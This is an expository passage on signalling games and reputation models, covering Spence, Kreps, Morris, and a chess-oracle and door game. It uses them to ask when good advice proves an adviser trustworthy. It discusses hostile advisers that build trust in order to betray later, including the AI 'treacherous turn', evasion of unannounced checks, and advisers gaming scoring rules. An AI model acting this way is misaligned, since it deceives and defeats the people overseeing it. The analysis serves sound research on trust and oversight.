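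A friendly adviser loses nothing by giving this proof, since it wants the advisee to have the great prize anyway. But the proof comes only once the advisee has the 100, when the adviser's second suggestion can add only about 9 to what a random choice would bring. The proof also depends on a hostile adviser being able to do little harm in the second round. If one of the other doors hid a bad enough trap, a hostile adviser would let the advisee have the 100 in order to be trusted in the second round.

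### What Spence's workers pay

In other games the friendly type has to give something up to prove that it is friendly. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagines an employer facing two groups of workers. The less able produce 1 and the able produce 2. Education *y* costs a less able worker *y* and an able one *y*/2, and does not affect what either produces. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

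Being taken for able is then worth 1 to either type of worker. A less able worker skips the education if *y\** is above 1, and an able worker gets it if *y\**/2 is below 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are able. Spence's "critical assumption" is that education is more costly for less able workers. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing however expensive the education was.

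The smallest education level that separates able workers from less able ones is 1, or slightly more. It leaves an able worker with 1.5, and each further unit makes able workers worse off without affecting anyone else. Even the smallest separating signal can leave able workers worse off than if nobody could signal. Without signals, the employer would pay everyone the average product, which is more than 1.5 whenever fewer than half the workers are less able.

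### What to believe after an unexpected act

Spence's model has infinitely many separating equilibria, along with pooling ones. The intuitive criterion, which the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987, narrows them down by restricting what the employer may believe about an amount of education that no worker chooses. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, breaks the test into two steps:

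1. Take an act that nobody performs in the equilibrium, and rule out every type that would lose by it even if the receiver reacted in the best possible way.
2. Ask whether one of the remaining types would be sure to gain by the act, once the receiver believes that only those types could have performed it. If so, the equilibrium fails.

Suppose the employer demands an education of 1.5, which leaves able workers with 1.25, and an applicant arrives with 1.1. A less able worker with that education would end up with at most 0.9, compared with 1 for staying uneducated, so the employer should conclude that the applicant is able and pay 2. An able worker would then keep 1.45, so all able workers would switch to 1.1 and the requirement of 1.5 would not last. The same argument works against any requirement above 1. It also rules out pooling, because there is always an amount of education that only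 able workers would find worth getting. Ray (2006), in *Refinements of Sequential Equilibrium*, proves that the separating outcome with the least education is the only outcome in the two-type model that survives this argument.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that the criterion changes the employer's beliefs about educated workers but not about uneducated ones. Suppose only 1% of workers are less able, so that without education everyone earns 1.99. One worker then gets 0.015 of education. A less able worker could get at most 1.985 by doing that, so under the criterion the employer concludes that this one is able. But if all the able workers did the same, the employer would infer that anyone without education was less able and would pay them 1. The less able would then want the 0.015 of education too, and the employer could no longer use it to tell the two groups apart.

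The criterion would leave able workers with 1.5 and the others with 1 here, when both could have had 1.99. Zeng's alternative compares whole equilibria and, in this game, selects the one that able workers like best, which is pooling if fewer than half the workers are less able. By the same logic, a friendly adviser that is already trusted a lot might reasonably skip a proof that requires a sacrifice, and the advisee should not trust it less for this. But an advisee has more reason than Spence's employer to insist on proof. The employer pays workers what it expects them to produce, so it breaks even on average whether or not it can tell them apart, while an advisee who doesn't identify a hostile adviser suffers from the bad advice.

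Players may also arrive at an equilibrium by trial and error. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, ran standard learning algorithms on small signalling games. The algorithms reliably reached strict equilibria, in which any player who changed strategy alone would do worse. The separating outcome that requires the least sacrifice can be one of these. The algorithms mostly failed when the only equilibrium was partially separating. This is encouraging for the plan to train chess oracles by machine learning. However, the result doesn't cover the two-door game, whose equilibrium isn't strict because the hostile adviser doesn't care which of the eight empty doors it names.

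The intuitive criterion doesn't help much with the two-door game either. A suggestion doesn't affect the adviser's payoff until somebody acts on it. In a babbling equilibrium, both types name doors at random, so no suggestion is unexpected and the criterion doesn't apply. A friendly adviser can prove that it is friendly only if the advisee is willing to try its advice once.

### When imitation gets cheaper

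A proof that works today can fail later if it becomes easier to copy. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who show their ability through a piece of work, such as a cover letter, and can buy AI help with it. The employer sees the letter but not how the applicant wrote it. The help saves weak writers more effort than strong ones, so weak writers start using it for less ambitious letters than strong writers do.

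In an invented example that fits Vaccari's assumptions, half the applicants are strong, and a rating of "strong" is worth 10 more than a rating of "weak". Each unit of letter quality lowers a strong writer's payoff by 1 and a weak writer's by 2. Without AI, strong applicants send letters of quality 5. Such a letter lowers their payoff by 5 and would lower a weak applicant's by 10, which is as much as the better rating would add.

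Now a company offers an AI tool for a subscription of 3. With it, each unit of quality costs a weak writer 0.5 and a strong writer 0.4, including usage fees and the effort of editing. A weak applicant willing to spend 10 can now produce a letter of quality 14. Although the tool makes writing cheaper for everyone, strong applicants would have to match that quality to prove they are strong, which would cost them 8.6 instead of 5.

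In Vaccari's model, strong applicants don't try to distinguish themselves. Everyone sends a letter of quality 2, the level at which the subscription becomes worthwhile for weak writers. Above that level, each extra unit of quality costs 0.5 for a weak writer with the tool and 1 for a strong writer working by hand. Vaccari assumes that the employer attributes an unexpected letter to the type with more to gain from sending it, so the employer would attribute a slightly better letter to a weak applicant with a subscription. To stand out, a strong applicant would have to go beyond quality 20, spending 9 more than on the shared letter to gain 5. In general, pooling survives when the shared letter costs weak applicants no more than they gain from an average rating, and standing out costs strong applicants at least as much as they would gain from full recognition.

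If only 30% of applicants are strong, the average rating is too low to make the shared letter worthwhile for every weak applicant. About 64% of weak applicants send it and the rest give up, so an applicant who sends the letter has a 40% chance of being strong, compared with 30% for applicants overall. The remedy in the model is evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. A trial long enough to reduce a weak applicant's payoff by 10 restores full separation. A shorter trial may end complete pooling but still leave some weak applicants undetected.

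Data from Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short jobs, fit the main idea. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely applications for coding jobs matched the job advertisement. Before large language models spread, an application tailored one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. In their simulation of a market without such signals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

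Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site around April 2023, when it launched its own AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailoring a letter and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell the difference. Employers gave more weight to workers' past records. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages. Galdin and Silbert's simulation therefore shows what losing the signal could do, but no matching change has been measured in the market as a whole.

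Tools that make writing easier do less harm when they improve only the parts of a signal that readers already discount. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models helped weaker applicants most, but that the gains were concentrated in standardised passages and won them no extra interviews. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI could even make ability easier to see under some conditions. Whether the constraints still hold depends on whether the tools save more effort for friendly advisers or for hostile ones. A long and careful explanation is good evidence of an adviser's goodwill only while a hostile adviser would find it hard to write one.

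### Advice the advisee can check

A friendly adviser may do better to offer something whose merit the advisee can see. Miller and colleagues wonder whether a friendly chess oracle would suggest only moves that the player can understand. These won't always be the best moves, because perfect endgame play can look bizarre to people. A friendly oracle may therefore need to look for strong moves that people can recognize as strong.

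Suppose a player has a 50% chance of winning alone. The best move would raise this to 90%, but the player can't see why. A weaker move would raise it to 70%, and the player can confirm this. A friendly adviser should suggest the best move only if the player is more than 50% likely to follow it. If the player is less likely to follow it, the adviser suggests the weaker move, and the chance of winning is 20 percentage points lower than it would be with the best move. This is a loss for both of them, because they have the same payoff.

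Advice that passes a reliable check is worth following whoever gives it, but it doesn't always show whether the adviser is friendly. A hostile adviser might suggest the 70% move if it expected to take back more than 20 points later. And if the player would have found the move anyway, the hostile adviser loses nothing by suggesting it. The most convincing advice is therefore hard to find but easy to check, such as a forced checkmate in four moves that the player has overlooked. An adviser who wanted the player to lose would never point it out. Suggesting other strong moves is also risky for a hostile adviser because, as Miller and colleagues note, the player may reach a position good enough to win without further help.

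Checking an adviser's claims exposes ignorance better than hostility. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026), a judge with a rough estimate of the truth must pick out the expert from two speakers, one of whom is a quack who knows nothing. In the equilibrium that serves the judge best, the expert tells the truth and the quack guesses. If the truth lies between −1 and 1 and the judge's estimate is off by at most 0.1, the quack's guess fits the estimate less than one time in ten. A judge with a better estimate catches the quack more often. But a hostile adviser knows the truth, so it can choose the most harmful claim that still fits what the advisee knows.

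Where a check does work, it can spare the better type from having to signal. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's job-market model to include employers who can partly judge workers' ability for themselves. Some able workers then skip the education they would otherwise use as a signal, and the better-informed employers hire them.

Being judged can also make honest advice worse. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) models a well-meaning expert who can say either "do it" or "do it if a certain condition holds". The conditional advice is more accurate if the expert is competent, but its success or failure also gives the advisee evidence about the expert's competence. In one example, the expert has a 25% chance of being competent, and adding the condition raises the chance of a correct decision from 50% to 60%. An expert who cares enough about reputation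 leaves the condition out. Although this expert avoids a test and the chess adviser seeks one, both give less accurate advice because they want to be trusted.

### False separation

In a false separating equilibrium, the advisee is certain that the adviser is friendly but is wrong. This can result from a mistake about what a hostile adviser is able or willing to do.

Employers who read AI-written letters as a sign of effort would be misjudging what applicants are able to do. Cui and colleagues found that experienced employers reduced the weight they gave to tailoring more than inexperienced employers did. They suggest that experienced employers may have known the applicants well enough to notice the change. If so, the other employers continued for a while to give weak applicants credit for letters they could not have written a year earlier. A chess player is even more exposed to this mistake,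 because only a strong player knows which traps a much stronger one could set.

A proof based on what a hostile adviser *would not* do can work despite a large gap in skill, but the advisee must know what the adviser wants. In the two-door game, finding the great prize proves friendliness because a hostile adviser wants the advisee's total to be low. Suppose that, out of 100 advisers, 15 are friendly, 80 are hostile in that way, and 5 care only about getting the advisee to open one particular door in the second round. Those 5 lose nothing by giving away the great prize, so they do it to gain trust. An advisee who overlooks them will be certain that the adviser is friendly after finding the prize, but the correct probability is 15/20, or 75%. At 75%, the advisee should follow the next suggestion only if an enemy could do less than three times as much harm as a friend could do good.

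## When does good advice fail to prove good intentions?

Good advice doesn't prove that an adviser is friendly if a hostile adviser would also give it in order to do more harm later. Miller and colleagues illustrate this by adding a trap behind one of the doors in their two-door game. The trap goes off only if the advisee opens that door second, and it does much more harm than the great prize does good. They argue that this version has no separating equilibrium, because a hostile adviser would copy anything a friendly one could do to make the advisee trust its second suggestion, and then send the advisee into the trap.

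A model without doors makes it easier to compare what a hostile adviser gives up to win trust with the harm it can do once trusted.

### What a hostile adviser will pay for trust

In the 2020 version of their paper, Miller and colleagues suggest a task in which the advisee designs the cheapest bridge that will stand up in a physics simulation. A hostile adviser would propose changes that look like improvements but introduce a hidden flaw.

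Suppose an engineer with this task gets two tips from the same adviser. The engineer can check the first tip, and a good one saves them *B*. They must follow or decline the second without being able to check it. Following it saves a further *g* if the adviser is friendly and causes a loss of *H* if the adviser is hostile. Declining it changes nothing. A friendly adviser always gives a good first tip. A hostile adviser can do the same, or give a useless first tip and reveal that it is hostile.

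After a good first tip, the engineer should follow the second only if the probability that the adviser is friendly is above the trust threshold, which is *H*/(*H* + *g*) here. For the hostile adviser, a good first tip costs *B*, and it gets back *H* only if the engineer follows the second tip. There are three cases:

- If *H* is less than *B*, copying the friendly adviser costs more than it can ever bring in. Only friendly advisers give good first tips, so the types separate.
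- If *H* is greater than *B* and the prior *p* is above the threshold, every hostile adviser copies. The types pool, the engineer's belief stays at *p*, and the engineer follows the second tip anyway.
- If *H* is greater than *B* and *p* is below the threshold, hostile advisers copy some of the time.

In the last case, it is not stable for all hostile advisers to copy or for none to. If all of them copied, the engineer's belief would stay at *p* and the engineer would decline the second tip, so the hostile advisers would have given away *B* and gained nothing. If none copied, a good first tip would prove that the adviser was friendly and the engineer would follow the second tip, so a hostile adviser would gain by copying.

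Let *m* be the probability that a hostile adviser copies. By Bayes' rule, the engineer's belief after a good first tip is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*). The engineer is willing to follow some of the time only if this equals the threshold, which gives

*m* = *pg* / ((1 − *p*)*H*).

Let *f* be the probability that the engineer follows the second tip. The hostile adviser is willing to copy some of the time only if *fH* equals *B*, so *f* = *B*/*H*.

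Suppose *B* is 100, *g* is 250, *H* is 1,000 and the prior is 0.5. The threshold is then 0.8. Out of 1,000 advisers, all 500 friendly ones give a good first tip, and so do 125 of the 500 hostile ones. A good first tip comes from a friendly adviser 80% of the time, so the engineer is indifferent between following the second tip and ignoring it, and follows it one time in ten. A friendly adviser could have saved the engineer 350, but saves only 125 on average.

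The prior affects the outcome in an unusual way:

| Prior that the adviser is friendly | Hostile adviser copies | Belief after a good first tip | Engineer follows the second tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% of the time | 0.8 | 10% of the time |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.9 | Always | 0.9 | Always |

Below the threshold, a good tip raises the engineer's belief to 0.8 whatever it was before, because hostile advisers copy less often when the engineer is more suspicious. Above the threshold, a good tip doesn't change the belief, even though an engineer who already trusts the adviser is the easiest for a hostile one to harm.

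The second tip also makes hostile advisers more useful at the start. With only one tip, they would never help, and the engineer would gain 50 on average from the friendly half. With two, some hostile advisers help in the hope of betraying the engineer later, and the average gain rises to 62.5.

A betrayal may also fail. Miller and colleagues point out that a hostile chess adviser can be exposed, and lose its influence over the game, if the opponent misses the winning reply. So a hostile adviser has to multiply *H* by its chance of success before comparing it with *B*. With the figures above, a hostile adviser that was sure the engineer would listen would still copy if its betrayals worked more than one time in ten.

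### Disarming the trap

A friendly adviser can restore separation either by giving a favour worth more than *H* or by reducing *H*. In the trap game it can reduce *H*, because the trap goes off only if the advisee opens the trapped door second. The adviser can therefore send the advisee to that door first, when it is harmless, and then to the great prize.

Miller and colleagues don't discuss this move. Their claim about separation, which is worded the same way in the 2020 paper and the version published in 2021, is correct only if an advisee who opens the trapped door first can't recognise the trap. Neither version specifies whether the advisee can.

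Take ten doors, with prizes of 100 and 10, a trap that costs 1,000, and seven empty doors. The prior is 0.5. Suppose the advisee can recognise a disarmed trap. They open the first door that the adviser suggests, and they follow the second suggestion only if the first led to the trap. Otherwise they pick one of the nine remaining doors at random, since the rules require them to open two. A hostile adviser then has these options:

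| What the hostile adviser suggests first | Advisee gets from first door | Advisee expects from second door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trap | 0 | 0, because the trusted adviser now names an empty door | 0 |
| The great prize | 100 | −990/9, or −110 | −10 |
| The small prize | 10 | −900/9, or −100 | −90 |
| An empty door | 0 | −890/9, about −99 | About −99 |

The friendly adviser suggests the trap and then the great prize, for a total of 100. The hostile adviser does best by suggesting an empty door, even though this reveals that it is hostile, because the advisee then ends up with −99 instead of the 0 they would get if it copied the friendly adviser. An advisee who finds the trap can therefore be certain that the adviser is friendly. They still end up with 10 less than if they had trusted a friendly adviser from the start, because they could then have had both prizes.

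The advisee also has to be willing to open the first suggested door. If they avoided the suggested door in both rounds, they would expect about 24 with a friendly adviser and −87 with a hostile one. Compared with this, following the first suggestion gains 76 if the adviser is friendly and loses 12 if it is hostile. Following it is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the adviser is friendly is above about 0.14, well below the prior of 0.5.

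The engineer's model shows why the proof works. Disarming the trap removes a one-in-nine chance of losing 1,000, so this favour is worth about 111 (*B*). After that, a trusted adviser can do at most 12 worth of harm (*H*), by naming an empty door when a random choice would have gained the advisee 12 on average. A hostile adviser can't do the same favour and then use the trap, because the favour disarms it.

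Disarming the trap is stronger proof of friendliness when the trap is more harmful. With these prizes, disarming separates the types whenever the trap's harm exceeds 110. If the harm is less than about 99, finding the great prize first still proves friendliness, as in the game without a trap. If the harm is between these values, neither action proves friendliness.

If a disarmed trap looks like an empty door, Miller and colleagues are right. A hostile adviser would suggest an empty door, let the advisee believe that the trap was gone, and then send them into it. A friendly adviser might still disarm the trap, but this would not earn the advisee's trust. If the advisee will open the first suggested door and then choose at random, disarming the trap looks worse to them than finding the great prize first, but it leads to an expected total of 12 rather than −10.

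An everyday parallel to disarming is a financial adviser who insists that an independent bank hold the client's money. An adviser who planned to steal the money would lose the opportunity by doing the same, but the client has to be able to confirm that the bank is independent.

### Long records of good advice

Usually an adviser can't remove its own power to do harm, and the advisee can judge the adviser only by its record. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In the model, people become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. This gives a reason for long-term arrangements without binding contracts, but someone with a good reputation may eventually gain by exploiting it. According to Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, the hostile adviser in Sobel's model sometimes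 tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise the usual pattern in such models as early trust-building followed by exploitation, which permanently destroys trust.

Suppose, in the engineer's model, that the adviser gives *K* tips the engineer can check, each worth *B*, before giving one they can't check. A hostile adviser has to give all *K* to keep the engineer's trust, so copying a friendly adviser now means giving help worth *KB*. If each tip is worth 100 and a betrayal does 1,000 in harm, a record of more than ten good tips proves the adviser is friendly.

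Five good tips don't prove that the adviser has good intentions. The first raises the engineer's belief that it does from 0.5 to 0.8, as before. The next four leave that belief unchanged, because a hostile adviser willing to give the first tip is even more willing to continue. It has fewer good tips left to give before the same betrayal. The engineer follows the final tip half the time instead of a tenth of the time, because a hostile adviser won't give five good tips unless its betrayal has a better chance of success.

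Whether good advice proves good intentions depends on how its total value compares with the harm of one betrayal. A thousand correct answers to questions worth 0.50 each total only 500, so they would not rule out a betrayal that does 1,000 in harm. Advice that the engineer would have worked out alone adds nothing to the total.

An adviser whose payoffs are exactly opposed to the advisee's also has no reason to delay a betrayal if every round offers the same opportunity. Each good tip lowers its own payoff, and waiting won't make the betrayal more damaging. It builds a record of good advice only when it expects a bigger opportunity later. Chess offers such opportunities, because a single move can decide the game after many that did not. Miller and colleagues suggest that their experiments might show something like what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI system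 behaves well to hide its intentions until it is ready to act on them.

### Advisers who enjoy the job

A bad adviser that benefits from the role has another reason to behave well. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, give an example in which a board fills a post for five terms. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. A riskier candidate is worth 1 in a term when they carry out the board's preferred policy and 0 when they carry out the opposite. The board thinks this candidate is sincere with probability one third. If insincere, the candidate gets 3 from holding the post and carrying out their own policy, 2 from holding it and carrying out the board's, and 1 from being out of office.

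For a single term, the board would choose the safe candidate. Over five terms, Salonen and Wiberg find an equilibrium in which it starts with the riskier one:

1. In the first three terms, even an insincere candidate carries out the board's policy.
2. In the fourth, an insincere candidate does so half the time.
3. If the fourth term goes well, the board's belief in the candidate's sincerity rises to one half, and it reappoints them half the time. An insincere candidate then carries out the opposite policy.

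After three terms of perfect behaviour, the board's belief is still exactly one third, because both types behaved the same way. The board still does well, getting about 4.17 on average over the five terms, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. If it had known from the start that the candidate was insincere, it would have chosen the safe one and missed the terms of good behaviour.

In this equilibrium, a board with *n* terms left should appoint the riskier candidate if the probability that the adviser is sincere is above 0.5 to the power of *n*. With ten terms left, 0.1% is enough. The pattern comes from *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), which describes a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, one after another. An ordinary store loses money by starting a price war, but there is a small probability that the store is tough and likes fighting.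 In one of the paper's examples, this probability is 10%. If there were only one competitor, it would stay out only if the probability were above 50%. If there were 100 competitors in turn, the first 97 would stay out, because even an ordinary store would fight them to protect its reputation.

The end of the relationship matters in all these models because nobody protects a reputation they will not use again. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, finds something similar for double agents who serve two rival agencies. The arrangement lasts only while both agencies' beliefs stay within a certain range, and it always collapses eventually.

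An advisee therefore needs to know what a bad adviser would want. A bad adviser that likes being consulted may give good advice for years and start giving bad advice near the end. One that only wants the advisee to do badly will give bad advice when it would do the most damage, which could be at any time.

### Records that nobody checks

These models assume that everyone finds out whether the adviser behaved well. In *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025), the receiver finds out only by paying for a check. If the check shows that the sender told the truth, the receiver's belief that the sender is honest rises. If the receiver trusts the advice without checking, that belief doesn't change, however long the relationship has lasted.

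Receivers in this model check less as the record of honesty grows. This saves money, but a strategic sender deceives when it thinks the receiver is unlikely to check, so a good record makes deception more attractive. Lukyanov also predicts that relationships tend to end in clusters after bursts of checking. Checks are most useful if the adviser can't recognise them in advance, since an adviser that can will give bad advice only when it isn't being checked.

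Honest mistakes also make an adviser's record harder to interpret. Morris describes a version of Sobel's model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque in which advisers have imperfect information. Suppose a friendly adviser's tips fail 10% of the time, and a betrayal always looks like a failed tip. An advisee who was 95% sure that the adviser was friendly would still be about 66% sure after one betrayal. If the advisee only needs to be 50% sure to follow advice, an unfriendly adviser can betray them again.

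A known enemy can build a useful reputation too. Bils and colleagues model a spy who may have a secret source of information about a target. The spy leaves the information unused for a while to appear ignorant, and the target then acts more openly.

### Honest advisers who hide the truth

A friendly adviser may distort advice to look unbiased, just as Davies's expert simplified advice to look competent. Morris considers an adviser who shares the listener's aims but whom the listener suspects of a particular bias. In one of his examples, an investor asks a financial adviser about a risky asset. The adviser may be honest, or may want to get rid of surplus stock and so always push the investor to buy more.

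The model has two rounds. In each, the asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and the adviser has information that is right with a probability between one half and one. The adviser recommends for or against buying. The more likely the investor thinks the asset is to do well, the more they invest. Everyone then sees how the asset did, and the investor updates their opinion of the adviser before the second round.

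Suppose the information is right three quarters of the time, the investor's prior is 0.5, and biased advisers care equally about both rounds. Biased advisers then recommend buying every time. If honest ones report what they know, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| First recommendation | How the asset does | Belief that the adviser is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Well | 0.43 |
| Buy | Badly | 0.20 |
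| Don't buy | Either way | 1 |

In this model, an honest adviser loses reputation by recommending that the investor buy an asset, even if the asset does well, and gains reputation by recommending against it, even if that advice turns out to be wrong. An honest adviser with good news about the asset therefore has to choose between helping the investor now and being more persuasive next time. The adviser wants a good reputation only so that the investor will listen to its later advice, which is in the investor's interest.

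With these figures, Morris's formulas imply that an honest adviser passes on the good news as long as the second decision matters no more than about 12 times as much as the first. Above that ratio, full honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Morris also proves that the first round conveys no information if the second decision is important enough.

This result is surprising because in Spence's job market a stronger wish to stand out makes separation easier. Education in that model is a fixed burden for each type of worker, whereas the harm from a misleading recommendation depends on how seriously the investor takes it. As honest advisers say "don't buy" more often, that advice carries less information about the asset, so giving it falsely does less harm. Biased advisers also have more reason to say "don't buy", because saying "buy" now damages their reputation more and is less likely to persuade.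 In the end both types say the same thing, and the investor learns nothing about the asset or the adviser.

In Morris's model, judging advisers by what they say can help or hurt the investor. It helps when biased advisers give less biased advice at first to protect their reputation, and when the investor learns which advisers are biased. But honest advisers may also hide what they know, which hurts the investor. When the first decision matters enough for honest advisers to tell the truth, the investor is better off keeping track of reputations. If concern for reputation keeps all advisers from revealing what they know in the first round, the investor loses that information and learns nothing about the advisers.

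#### Which suspicions distort advice

An adviser who simply wants the advisee to do badly does not cause this problem. In Sobel's model, as Morris explains, the hostile adviser wants the opposite of the right action in every state, so no particular recommendation is a sign of hostility, and an honest adviser loses nothing by telling the truth. The same is true of the friendly chess oracle in the main version of Miller and colleagues' proposal. But they also suggest an oracle whose only aim is to get the opponent's queen captured at some point in the game. If the player suspected this aim, a friendly oracle might hesitate to recommend capturing the queen even when that was the best move.

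Honest advisers can tell the truth if the investor thinks a dishonest adviser is equally likely to want too much investment or too little, because neither recommendation then looks worse than the other. But Morris notes that this depends on there being only two possible messages. With a wider range, honest advisers would be tempted towards the middle, since extreme recommendations would look biased.

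An earlier draft, Morris (1997), also considers bad advisers who are truthful but poorly informed. They are more likely than competent advisers to report something strange, because they make more errors. A competent scientist may therefore keep quiet about a result until a series of more ordinary findings has established their reputation, but only if the result is very surprising. An advisee who wants to hear unwelcome or unlikely truths needs to be careful about holding them against the adviser.

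### Starting with small stakes

An advisee can begin with low-stakes decisions and raise the stakes if the advice is good, instead of waiting for a record to build up. *Screening for Mr. Good Bob* (Kreps 2018), an exploratory draft, works out how fast the stakes can grow. Kreps credits the basic idea to Sobel and to the economist Joel Watson.

Suppose that in each round at full stakes the advisee gains 100 from a good tip and loses 1,000 from a betrayal, and that smaller stakes reduce both in proportion. The advisee always notices a betrayal and then ends the relationship. One round at 1% of full stakes, followed by full stakes, would be a poor test, because a hostile adviser would accept a loss of 1 by giving one good tip and then do 1,000 of damage.

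To make a hostile adviser reveal itself early, the advisee has to raise the stakes slowly enough that the adviser gains nothing by waiting. If the stakes are a fraction *s* of the full amount this round and *t* next round, betraying now does 1,000*s* of damage. An adviser that waits loses 100*s* by giving a good tip this round, but can do 1,000*t* of damage in the next. Waiting is better for it only if *t* is more than 1.1 times *s*, so the stakes can grow by at most 10% a round. In general, if a betrayal does *r* times as much harm as a good tip does good, the limit is 1/*r*. The limit is higher if the adviser is impatient. In this example, it rises to about 22% if the adviser values the next round at 90% of the current one.

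If the adviser is friendly, slow growth means that for many rounds the advisee gets less help than they could. The table compares starting points, assuming a patient hostile adviser, a prior of 0.5 and growth of just under 10% a round. The last column weights the two kinds of loss equally.

| Starting stakes | Rounds below full stakes | Loss to a hostile adviser | Help missed from a friendly one | Average loss |
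|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 10 | About 3,840 | About 1,930 |
| 10% | 25 | 100 | About 1,520 | About 810 |
| 50% | 8 | 500 | About 230 | About 360 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |

Starting at 1% almost eliminates the danger from a hostile adviser, but it is by far the worst policy in the table. If we treat growth as continuous and the relationship as long, the average loss from starting at a fraction *s* is

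*H* × [*p*(ln(1/*s*) − 1 + *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*],

where *H* is the harm of a betrayal at full stakes. This is lowest when *s* equals *p*. An advisee who thinks the adviser is 50% likely to be friendly should therefore start at about half of full stakes, and one who thinks it is 10% likely should start at about a tenth. The rule depends on the assumptions here, especially that the advisee can scale everything down in proportion and catches every betrayal.

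#### Why the plan may fall apart

Kreps emphasises that the advisee has to commit to the slow schedule, and doubts that this is easy. If a hostile adviser would betray in the first round, an advisee who gets good advice in that round knows that the adviser is friendly. Both would then want to go straight to full stakes. But a hostile adviser who expects this will behave well in the first round and wait until the stakes are full to betray. The schedule therefore works only if the advisee will stick to it after it has stopped being useful. Kreps suggests that an employer who deals with many people over time might do so to protect its reputation for keeping to announced plans.

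Hostile advisers may also differ in how much they gain from betrayal. Kreps shows that those with more to gain never betray earlier than those with less, and may betray later. Raising the stakes by just under 10% a round exposes an adviser whose betrayal does ten times as much harm as a good tip does good. If betrayal does twenty times as much harm, the stakes must grow by less than 5% a round, so on the faster schedule that adviser will keep giving good advice until the stakes are close to their maximum. A schedule designed for ordinary hostile advisers can therefore fail to expose the most dangerous ones until they have built up a long record of good advice.

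Raising the stakes can serve a different purpose when the person being advised has the hidden aims. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a receiver who may misuse what an honest adviser tells them. One example is a manufacturer who recommends retail prices to a shop that may have other goals. If the possible conflict is large and the receiver's initial reputation is bad enough, the stakes increase over time in the equilibrium that is best for everyone. This way, the receiver always has enough to lose in later rounds to make good behaviour worth considering now.

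Atakan and colleagues find that neither side wants to expose a biased receiver at the start. An exposed receiver would get no more information, and the adviser would rather inform even a biased receiver than leave them to guess. The stakes therefore rise just fast enough to keep a biased receiver indifferent between good and bad behaviour. When the possible conflict is larger, the stakes start smaller and grow faster. Kreps's advisee has to avoid such fast growth, because it would give a hostile adviser a reason to wait.

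## Which rewards and tests deter manipulative advice?

In the games so far, the advisee decides how far to trust an adviser but can't change what the adviser gains from its advice. Some advisees can set that reward, as when a company writes its consultants' contracts or an AI developer chooses which answers to reward during training. If the adviser cares only about the reward, the advisee just has to find one that honest advice maximises. An adviser with aims of its own is harder to deal with, because the reward has to outweigh whatever the adviser gains by misleading the advisee. Where no reward can do that, the advisee can still test the adviser before relying on it.

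### Paying for accurate forecasts

A scoring rule pays a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if no report has a higher expected payment than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment.

A common example penalises the squared error. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the forecaster loses the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* expects to lose

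*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so honesty is best. The first term is the loss from the event being hard to predict. A weather forecaster can't change it, since the forecast doesn't affect the weather.

An adviser can lower its expected error by misreporting if its advice decides which action the advisee tries. Suppose action A succeeds 60% of the time and action B 10% of the time. The adviser knows this and reports a probability of success for each. The advisee takes the action with the higher reported probability, sees whether it succeeds, and scores the adviser on that action alone. If the adviser is honest, the advisee takes A, and the adviser's expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If the adviser instead claims that A succeeds only 5% of the time, the advisee takes B, and the expected error falls to 0.1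 × 0.9, or 0.09. The adviser talks A down because B's outcome is easier to predict, even though it has nothing against the advisee.

Oesterheld and Conitzer give a more extreme case in *Decision Scoring Rules*. The best action leads to one of many equally likely outcomes, and a second action always leads to the same bad outcome. An adviser scored by squared error gets a perfect score by recommending the second action.

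### Scoring rules for decisions

Squared error treats success and failure alike, so an adviser who honestly predicts a 10% chance of success expects the same score as one who honestly predicts a 90% chance. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), no symmetric rule like this works for an advisee who always takes the action that looks best, so the rule has to favour success.

*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes a rule of this kind by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. An adviser who reports a probability *q* that the chosen action will succeed receives 2*q* − *q*² if it succeeds and −*q*² if it fails. This is the squared-error penalty plus a bonus of 1 for success. An honest adviser who believes the probability is *p* expects to receive *p*², which is highest for the action most likely to succeed.

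| Adviser's report | Advisee takes | Expected pay, squared error only | Expected pay with the success bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
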